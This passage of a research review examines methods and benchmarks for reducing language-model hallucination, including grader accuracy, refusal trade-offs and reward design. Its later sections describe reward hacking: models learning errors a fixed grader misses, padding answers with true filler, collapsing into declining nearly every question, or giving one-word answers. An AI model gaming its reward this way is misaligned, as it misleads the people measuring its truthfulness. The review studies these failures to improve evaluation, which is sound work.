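Training for faithfulness alone roughly halved the scores for creative writing and general prompts. It also made summaries shorter, so some of the improvement may have come from leaving out detail, as with Vicuna's clinical notes under SynTra. Training with HARPO kept nearly all of the improvement in faithfulness, and the resulting model wrote better than the untrained one. But training for writing alone scored about 16 points higher than HARPO on creative writing.

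The order of training tasks made a large difference. With writing tasks first, the grader found hallucinations in nine of 831 summaries. It found them in 34 with random order and about 80 with writing tasks last, more than the 61 before any training. The last kind of task apparently had the most influence. This is stronger evidence that order matters than the easy-to-hard experiments provide, but it concerns the order of two conflicting skills, not of easier and harder tasks.

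Yu and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the results may be partly due to chance. The same grader supplied the rewards and counted the hallucinations, and it detected only 61% of the human-labelled summaries that contained one. A model that had learned to write the kinds of hallucination the grader misses would appear more faithful than it was.

### Computing and labour

Most of these methods use much of their compute to sample answers. KARL samples eight answers to each of 19,200 questions, 153,600 in total, and a model almost nine times the size of Llama grades all except the refusals. The 64-token limit on each answer keeps this manageable for short facts but would not work for long reasoning.

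Auto-CEI repeats its sampling and fine-tuning at every threshold it tries. Blocksworld has only 500 training problems, but sampling 16 answers to each over about three rounds produces about 24,000 answers per threshold. Even a search that stays at its starting threshold has to test a value on either side, for a total of about 72,000 answers. A developer who later wants a bolder or more cautious model can reuse some of this work by starting from the models the search has already produced.

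Song and colleagues give the clearest figures for total compute. In their experiments on unanswerable maths problems, 200 steps of reinforcement learning took about 70 A100 GPU-hours for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and about 150 for a model with 7 or 8 billion. With eight GPUs, the runs lasted roughly 9 and 19 hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, one of the larger runs costs about $300. Testing five mixtures of problems on all four of their models would take about 2,600 GPU-hours, or $5,200, so finding the right settings can cost much more than the final run.

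Human labour is harder to obtain. Song and colleagues had to check their generated problems themselves because they judged that crowd workers couldn't reliably tell whether a competition problem still had an answer. For HARPO's grader, people had to mark the exact unsupported passages in each response, which Yu and colleagues describe as much more laborious than giving a yes-or-no label. The grader also writes out its judgments, so it needs more computing than a conventional reward model that only produces a score.

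Other methods also need extra resources. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the reasoning missing from BoardgameQA's "unknown" questions. SCOPE and WIST have to run searches.

### A cheaper method without a curriculum

CASAL, from Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), trains part of one layer of a model and uses no reward or curriculum. It relies on evidence that a model's internal state already differs between questions it can and can't answer:

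1. The model answers each question ten times. A question counts as known if at least seven answers are right and unknown if at least seven are wrong. The method discards the rest.
2. For each question, the program records the activations, the numbers that represent the text at a chosen layer, at the question's last token. It averages them separately for known and unknown questions and takes the difference between the averages.
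3. It adds a multiple of this difference to the activations for each unknown question and subtracts it for each known one. The results are targets that lie further apart than the original activations.
4. It trains part of the layer to produce these targets, by minimising the squared distance from them.

The last step generates no text and uses only one layer in its calculation. Adding the difference each time the model answers a question would also make it decline more often, but training builds the change into the weights, so the model needs no extra computation afterward.

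Yang, Qiu and colleagues compared CASAL with three common methods. They trained on questions from the Wikipedia part of TriviaQA and tested on the web part. They define the hallucination rate as the share of unknown questions that the model tries to answer. The last column appears to be precision, because accuracy and refusals add up to more than 100% in some rows.

| Method | Unknown questions attempted | Known questions declined | Precision on known questions |
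|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50.7 | 7.9 | 95.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.4 | 15.1 | 90.3 |
| DPO | 33.8 | 16.3 | 88.1 |
| GRPO | 33.1 | 18.1 | 87.3 |
| CASAL | 32.4 | 11.7 | 90.1 |

CASAL attempted about as few unknown questions as the other trained models and declined fewer known ones, but it still lost answers. If the last column is precision, the share of known questions it answered correctly fell from about 88% to 80%. Assuming equal numbers of known and unknown questions, and that every attempt at an unknown one is wrong, its break-even penalty would be about 0.65. The same calculation gives about 0.14 on PopQA.

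Yang and colleagues summarise the reduction in hallucination as 30% to 40%, apparently meaning percentage points, but their results vary more than that. Hallucination fell by 18 points in the table above and by 51 on PopQA. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, it fell by 39 points on pictures of food, but refusals of questions the model knew the answers to rose from 13.9% to 25.4%. Scores for general knowledge and school maths hardly changed in the text-only tests.

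CASAL's main advantage is that it needs less data and compute. With 640 training examples, it matched or beat the other methods trained on 12,800, and it used about a thirtieth of the compute per token that LoRA needs. Yang and colleagues exclude the ten sampled answers per question from that compute figure because supervised fine-tuning and DPO need the same labels, but a developer still has to generate the answers. Getting 640 examples takes at least 6,400 answers, and more when many questions fall between known and unknown, but that is still far fewer than KARL's 153,600.

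The CASAL paper does not compare its method with KARL, TruthRL or Auto-CEI, and it tests only short answers and no reasoning models. CASAL is still a sensible baseline for any curriculum on short factual questions, because a curriculum that needs more resources and does no better would be hard to justify.

### How users respond to refusals

Declining to answer also has a downside for users. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people in the United States each read an AI system's responses to 18 questions. Depending on the group, the system refused to answer zero, two (11%) or four (22%) of the questions, with or without a short explanation. Half of the other responses were correct and half were hallucinated.

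On a scale from 1 to 5, people were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. Hallucinations fell in between, even though people rated them as less accurate than correct answers. When there were two refusals, adding an explanation, such as that the system had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When there were four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. People who strongly dislike uncertainty rated the refusing systems lower overall and were also worse at telling correct answers from hallucinations.

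Nahar and colleagues found that refusals did not make people trust the other answers more, and concluded that users don't take refusal as a sign of caution. But the refusals in their study replaced correct answers and hallucinations equally, so exactly half of the remaining answers were correct in every group. Like the invented model in the first section that withholds answers at random, the system had become no more precise, so participants were right not to trust it more. A system that mostly withheld wrong answers might gain more trust over time. Participants also had little reason to value caution, because they hadn't chosen the questions and a false answer did them no harm.

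Records of real conversations also suggest that refusals put people off. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) compared how often users sent another message after a model refused a prompt and after it answered a nearly identical one. Of 13 sets of conversations large enough for a precise estimate, seven showed a drop of 3 to 17 percentage points after a refusal, and the other six showed no clear effect. The models were refusing risky requests, and users may resent admissions of ignorance less. Kireyev also found that simple comparisons can exaggerate the effect. For the model Koala-13B, the gap shrank from 21 points to 3 after adjusting for the kinds of prompt it refused.

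Users may react less negatively to softer responses. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), which also concerns safety refusals, direct refusals produced the most negative reactions and partial answers the least. But the survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) describes an experiment in which hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less confident in a system and less willing to accept its answers. This is useful when an answer is wrong, but it can also lead people to reject correct answers.

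The break-even calculation can include users' dislike of refusals. If a wrong answer loses k points and declining loses a points instead of none, the effective penalty for a wrong answer is (k − a)/(1 + a). When k is 1 and a is 0.5, the effective penalty is 0.33. This is below KARL's break-even of 0.5 on NaturalQuestions, so the right-or-wrong reward would be the better choice. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, hallucinations scored roughly 1.6 points higher than refusals on satisfaction, and correct answers scored roughly 2.3 points higher. By satisfaction alone, the effective penalty was therefore below zero, so using such ratings as a reward would train the model to guess.

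## How factuality is judged and where the judging fails

The break-even penalties in the last section are only as accurate as the error rates they are based on. A flaw in the question, the reference answer, the grading or the final formula can change the measured hallucination rate even if the model hasn't changed.

### From a question to a percentage

The OpenAI model comparison described in the first section used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. One question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 54 United Nations missions and other bodies in 2019. The reference answer is 8,282. One model answered 8,333, about 0.6% too high, and the automatic grader marked it wrong. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) changed the reference to accept anything from 8,199 to 8,365, which made 8,333 correct.

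The choice of questions can skew a factuality benchmark. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions limited to short answers because those are easy to grade. The paper leaves open whether a model that improves on these questions also improves in long answers. Haas and colleagues, who produced a corrected version of SimpleQA, found that 119 of the original questions ask when a Colombian municipality was founded and that about a third of the whole set ask for a date, which gives an advantage to models that recall dates well.

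They cut the set to 1,000 questions and, where they had a choice, kept those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. GPT-4o and two later Claude models scored about four points lower on the new set than on the old one, while o4-mini scored three points higher. The selection may partly explain the lower scores, although the Gemini models' scores changed little. Cheng and colleagues also limited their FACTS recall test to questions that were hard for existing models. A 45% error rate on such questions doesn't mean that a model gets 45% of ordinary questions wrong.

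The reference answer can also be wrong or disputed. Haas and colleagues compared sources for 1,218 questions and dropped 145 of them because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 56.5, and accepting a range for numerical answers raised it to 58.4, with no change in the model. Removing the easiest remaining questions then lowered the score to 55.6. Cheng and colleagues guard against bad references by requiring support from Wikipedia and using only facts that don't change or that the question ties to a date.

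To find answers that confuse the grader, Haas and colleagues had it grade each response ten times with a lot of randomness, then read the responses whose grades varied most. Some added information or corrected the question, and others were half-refusals. When a question asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department, one model replied that the show never gives an exact number. A grader could call that a wrong answer or an abstention, and the choice affects the results of studies that train models to abstain. The revised grading instructions settle one such case by counting a response as declined if it lists several possible answers without committing to one.

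The last step combines the counts into a score. SimpleQA's score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and precision, which equals 2A/(1 + t), where A is accuracy and t is the share of questions the model attempts. A guess raises the score whenever its chance of being right is above half the current score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 55.6, so a guess with only a 28% chance of being right would raise its score. The table compares this score with one that subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

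| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | SimpleQA score | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 1.1 | 43.6 | 55.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 3.0 | 62.6 | 34.9 | −28.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 64.5 | 16.3 | 28.3 | 2.9 |

GPT-4o scores higher than Claude Opus 4 on one measure and far lower on the other. None of these models could search the web. Models with tools get nearly perfect scores on the same questions, so the benchmark measures only what a model can recall.

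### A benchmark that penalises wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, subtracts errors from the score. Its main score, or index, is the percentage of answers that are right minus the percentage that are wrong. An automated agent wrote its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in law, health, software and other fields. The models tested have no tools and are told in the prompt that declining is better than being wrong. Another model sorts their answers into right, partly right, wrong and declined. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models tested at launch.

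They also report a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did *not* get right. This differs from the error rate used so far. The table converts some published scores into shares of all questions. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions and leaves out some that had become too easy, so scores from the two versions aren't strictly comparable.

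| Model | Version | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | "Hallucination rate" (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39 | 49 | 81 | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36 | 31 | 49 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65 | 22 | 64 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67 | 24 | 73 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79 | 12 | 57 | 67 |

Models have improved a lot in a year. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first, with a score of 44. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Fable 5.2 first on both accuracy and the index, with a score of 67, which is more impressive because most models score lower on the new version than on the old. Memorised questions probably don't explain the scores, since models do almost equally well on published and secret questions.

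The hallucination rate is much harder to interpret. Suppose a model gets 79 questions right, gets 12 wrong, and declines 9. Its rate is 12 wrong answers out of the 21 questions it didn't get right, or 57%. If it then learned the answers to five of the questions it declined, its rate would rise to 12/16, or 75%, even though it would make no more errors than before. A low rate may also mean only that the model rarely answers. The lowest rate on the old version, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters.

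Even so, Google's models have clearly changed their behaviour. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives that model's rate as 88% in late 2025. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon now have the lowest rates on version 1.1, at 4%. Dropping easy questions can't explain much of the change, because the rate excludes questions that the model answers correctly.

Anthropic's models moved the other way for part of 2026. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1 in September, it got more questions right than Fable 5 but also more wrong, and the two changes cancelled out. Anthropic's report on a related model, Mythos 5.1, describes the same pattern on questions answered without search. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5, and its net score was slightly lower. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 gained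 7 points on the index over its predecessor, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Whether the models seem to be improving or declining therefore depends on which of these two measures is used.

Developers sometimes publish more detailed figures. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, says the model answered 70.2% of SimpleQA Verified correctly. On a deliberately hard multilingual test, it was right about a third of the time, wrong 12.1% of the time and unsure 55.2% of the time. Published scores may also reflect more than one model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 in June, Anthropic's system passed 9% of the questions to an older model, Opus 4.8, which answered them instead.

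### What grader errors do to a result

All of this assumes that the grader is right. Let h be the true share of answers with a hallucination, s the share of those hallucinations that the grader catches, and f the share of sound answers that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is

s × h + f × (1 − h).

The table shows what a hypothetical grader that catches 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 10% of sound answers would report for an untrained model and two trained ones.

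| Model | True rate | Hallucinations caught | Sound answers flagged | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10% | 90% | 10% | 18% |
| Hallucinates half as often | 5% | 90% | 10% | 14% |
| Hallucinates as often, less detectably | 10% | 60% | 10% | 15% |

The first trained model has halved its hallucinations, but its measured rate falls by less than a quarter. The second hasn't improved at all, yet its measured rate is only one point higher than the first model's.

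If s and f are known, a researcher can recover the true rate as (measured rate − f)/(s − f). For the first trained model, this gives (14 − 10)/80 = 5%, which is correct. For the second, using the catch rate from before training gives 6.25%, but the true rate is 10%. So the correction works only if someone has measured the grader's accuracy on the trained model's answers.

Reinforcement learning can push a model towards the second case, because errors that the grader misses earn full reward. Yang and colleagues deliberately trained their generator to produce such errors, but a model trained to be truthful against a fixed grader can also learn to produce them.

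The grader also flags sound answers, which make up half of those flagged in the first row (9 of 18) and about two thirds in the second (9.5 of 14). If the same grader supplies the training reward, a growing share of the penalties will fall on sound answers as the model improves.

### How accurate are current graders?

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested how well 12 general models and MiniCheck, the small fact-checking model behind the HaluCheck curriculum, could judge whether a document supports a statement. The examples came from 14 existing datasets. OpenAI's o1, with nine worked examples in its prompt, had the highest macro-F1 at 88.7, and MiniCheck scored 81.2. On one dataset that needs complex reasoning, MiniCheck scored 59.3 and o1 scored 75.1.

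On evenly balanced data, a grader that scores 88.7 performs roughly like the invented grader above, if it makes both kinds of error equally often. Under the same assumptions, MiniCheck would have a catch rate of 81% and a false alarm rate of 19%. A true fall in the hallucination rate from 10% to 5% would then appear as a fall from 25% to 22%. Because training requires many judgments, developers often choose small graders, which distort the results the most.

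The test labels also had problems. Seo and colleagues looked for examples where the models disagreed with the human label but gave sound reasons, then checked 344 of these by hand. Of the 1,749 examples in their collection, 117 had the wrong label and 159 were ambiguous, about 16% in total. One statement about "United" came with an article about the "Red Devils". Both names refer to Manchester United, but a reader who doesn't follow football could reasonably call the statement unsupported. In the sample from one news dataset, corrections cut the number of statements labelled unsupported from 47 to 21.

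After the corrections, MiniCheck dropped from second place to fifth. Seo and colleagues warn against applying the 16% figure to the full datasets, because they filtered and rebalanced the data first. But 11 of the 14 datasets make up LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark used to compare the frozen and evolving generators in Hallucination Self-Play. With this many doubtful labels, the half-point difference between the two generators after one round looks very small, though the later gap of nearly 11 points is harder to dismiss.

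More recently, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained models with five published methods and scored them all in the same way in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* To check the automatic grader, VeriScore, two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing its verdicts. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84% of the claims. The two researchers matched each other on only 78%, so part of the disagreement comes from the task itself.

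Most of VeriScore's mistakes were rejections of true claims. Where both human labellers agreed, 97% of its acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. One cause is that it treats a true claim as false if its search finds no evidence for it. VeriScore counted 35% of the claims in the untrained model's biographies as supported. If its error rates on the hand-labelled sample applied there, the real figure would be about 57%.

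The choice of grader matters even for short answers, which seem easier to grade. When Amatya and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with another model as the grader, up to a third of the verdicts on TruthfulQA changed. The two largest differences between training methods remained.

### A model graded by its own detector

Using related data for both training and grading makes these problems worse. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) report that training cut a small model's hallucination rate from 85.5% to 37.7%, as measured by their own detector.

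One experiment began with HaluEval, a dataset that pairs good answers with false ones ChatGPT was asked to write. A detector trained to tell the two apart was right about 91% of the time on answers it hadn't seen. Qwen2.5-0.5B was then trained with DPO to prefer HaluEval's good answers to its false ones. Finally, the detector scored the model's answers to 4,500 new prompts.

The evaluation is circular because the model and the detector learned the same distinction. Both could have learned any regular difference between the good and false answers, even one unrelated to truth. If ChatGPT's false answers tended to be longer, for instance, DPO would train the model to write shorter ones, and the detector would rate them as factual.

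Chundru and Biswas's own tests suggest that something like this is possible. When they hid the source text from the detector, its F1 on questions and answers fell only from 0.97 to 0.96, so it could recognise most of the false answers without seeing the evidence. On summaries its F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.73, as one would expect from a detector that compares texts. The starting figure of 85.5% is also doubtful. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the detector did no better than chance and flagged nearly everything. It may also have flagged too much of the untrained model's output because the style was unfamiliar.

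The result has some value, because the prompts were new and the model learned to write answers more like HaluEval's good ones, so some of its answers are presumably more accurate. Chundru and Biswas acknowledge that the detector and the training pairs have a common origin, and that the detector isn't a gold standard. But the 48-point fall can't be read as a fall in false statements until a person, or a grader with different training, has checked the same answers. HARPO has a milder version of this problem, because its reward model also counted the hallucinations.

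### Splitting long answers into claims

A biography can be right about a birthplace and wrong about a prize, so FActScore (2023), the measure used for the HypoTermInstruct biography scores, grades each claim separately. SAFE (2024) extended this approach to subjects beyond biography. It rewrites vague references such as "he" so that each claim makes sense alone, and it drops irrelevant claims. VeriScore (2024) extracts only claims that can be checked, because its designers thought that FActScore treated every statement as checkable and that SAFE discarded too much. Amatya and colleagues use VeriScore with ten web search results per claim.

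If a response has T claims and S of them are supported, precision is S/T. Used alone, precision favours short and obvious answers. A biography with four safe claims, all correct, scores 100%, while one with 24 correct claims out of 30 scores 80%, although it contains six times as many correct claims. A model can also raise its precision by padding a response with obvious claims, such as that a physicist studied physics.

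Researchers usually correct for this by adding a form of recall. They pick a target number of supported claims, K, and define recall as S/K, capped at 1, where S is the number of supported claims in the response. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With K at 20, the four-claim biography scores 0.33 and the longer one 0.89. Supported claims beyond K do not raise recall, so the score depends on the choice of K. Amatya and colleagues found that changing K could move the score of the same responses by more than 0.1.

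Their results on 490 biographies show why precision should not be used alone. All the models started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last column uses a K of 20 and includes only relevant claims.

| Method | Claims per response | Supported | Precision (%) | F1@20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1 | 32.5 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8 | 32.4 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3 | 32.6 |
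| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1 | 29.1 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2 | 34.2 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4 | 3.6 |

FAITH has the highest precision because it writes roughly one sentence per person, and that sentence often contains no claims to check. On a second set of prompts, its precision was 10% when responses without claims counted as zero and 78% when they were left out.

VeriScore also gives full credit for true claims that have nothing to do with the question. When Amatya and colleagues removed claims that a filter flagged as irrelevant, precision on biographies fell by 4 to 7 points for the models that wrote at length, and by 11 to 15 points on general instructions. These drops are upper limits on the effect of irrelevant claims, because only 55% of the removed claims were actually irrelevant.

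Changing the evidence from web search to the subject's Wikipedia article had an even larger effect, lowering precision by about 20 points and changing the ranking of the methods. When the same response was split into claims twice, the two lists matched less than half the time. Two papers that both report "factual precision" on biographies may therefore have measured rather different things.

### When the score becomes the reward

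Once a score supplies the reward, a model will find its weak points. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) sets out the difficulties for online reinforcement learning, where every new answer needs a grade straight away. A model asked to rate the truth of a long text hallucinates itself. Checking claim by claim is more reliable, but it is normally too slow, and the model can exploit it by writing less or by drifting off the subject. The proposed reward combines a faster version of VeriScore with two safeguards:

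S/(1 + T) + a × log(1 + S) + b × J.

The first part is close to precision, the second rewards detail, and J is another model's rating of relevance. The constants a and b weight the safeguards. A response in the wrong format earns −1.

If b is small, adding irrelevant facts still raises the reward. Suppose an answer has ten claims and six are supported, so the first part of the reward is 6/11, or 0.55. Adding ten true statements about something else raises it to 16/21, or 0.76. Amatya and colleagues, who call the method FactGRPO, found that the reward did rise with the number of filler claims and that the relevance term contributed little.

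They describe this as reward hacking, and 36% of the trained model's biographies contained filler. But so did 36% to 46% of the biographies from each of the other models that wrote at length. The loophole exists, but there is no sign that training made the model use it more. Their run was only a tenth as long as the published one.

Two other methods failed more plainly. KnowRL gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for an error, so declining scores higher on average unless the model is more than 67% sure. Every run with the published learning rate, or without the preliminary fine-tuning, ended with the model declining nearly every question. FAITH learns from very short reference answers, and its reward accepts any answer contained in the reference, so the model learned to give one-word answers. On SimpleQA it never declined and got 95% of the questions wrong, whereas the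 untrained model declined 81% and got 15% wrong.

Precision can mislead on short questions too. FLAME raised precision on SimpleQA from 18.1% to 21.5% by declining to answer a little more often, but the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 3.4% to 3.2%.

Amatya and colleagues could not fully reproduce the published results of any of the five methods. On the shared tests, the only significant gains over the untrained model came from FAITH's one-word answers and from FactGRPO, which gained 1.7 points. The team trained each method once, on one model and with less computing than the original papers used, so the methods may work better than these results suggest. Still, a developer can't count on the published gains in a new setting.

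To remove partial credit, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a binary reward that passes or fails the whole response after a check against retrieved documents. True filler then can't make up for a false claim, but the pressure to be brief gets stronger. If each claim is independently right 90% of the time, a response with five claims passes 59% of the time and one with twenty passes 12% of the time.

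Training then needs another way to preserve detail. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which compares the binary and VeriScore rewards, subtracts a penalty for drifting from the model's original behaviour. For DPO, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* pairs only responses whose lengths differ by less than 10%, so that the model can't simply learn to prefer long or short ones. Amatya and colleagues suggest rewarding only claims that are supported and relevant. That would stop the model from earning reward with filler, but it would also make the reward depend on a relevance judge, and theirs was wrong about nearly half of the claims it rejected.

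### The minimum a study should report

A study that claims to reduce hallucination needs to report at least the following:

1. **All three rates.** The shares of correct, declined and wrong answers should appear for the untrained model, the trained model and the best simple alternative. Readers also need to know whether the model could search and whether the prompt invited it to say "I don't know".
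2. **An independent grader.** The model that measures the result should not have supplied the reward or learned from the same dataset. A second grader from another developer would show which differences survive the change.
3. **Human checks before and after training.** At a true hallucination rate of 10%, a random sample of 500 responses from each model contains about 50 hallucinations, enough to tell a grader that catches 90% from one that catches 60%. Seo and colleagues spent about four minutes on each of their difficult examples. At that speed, one person needs about 33 hours per model.
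4. **Length and detail.** For long answers, this means the number of claims per response, how many are supported, how many are relevant, and how the score treats a response with no claims at all.
5. **A kind of task that was absent from training.** A model trained on short trivia should also have to write a biography or summarise a document, and if it has learned to decline, the test should include questions that it could have answered.
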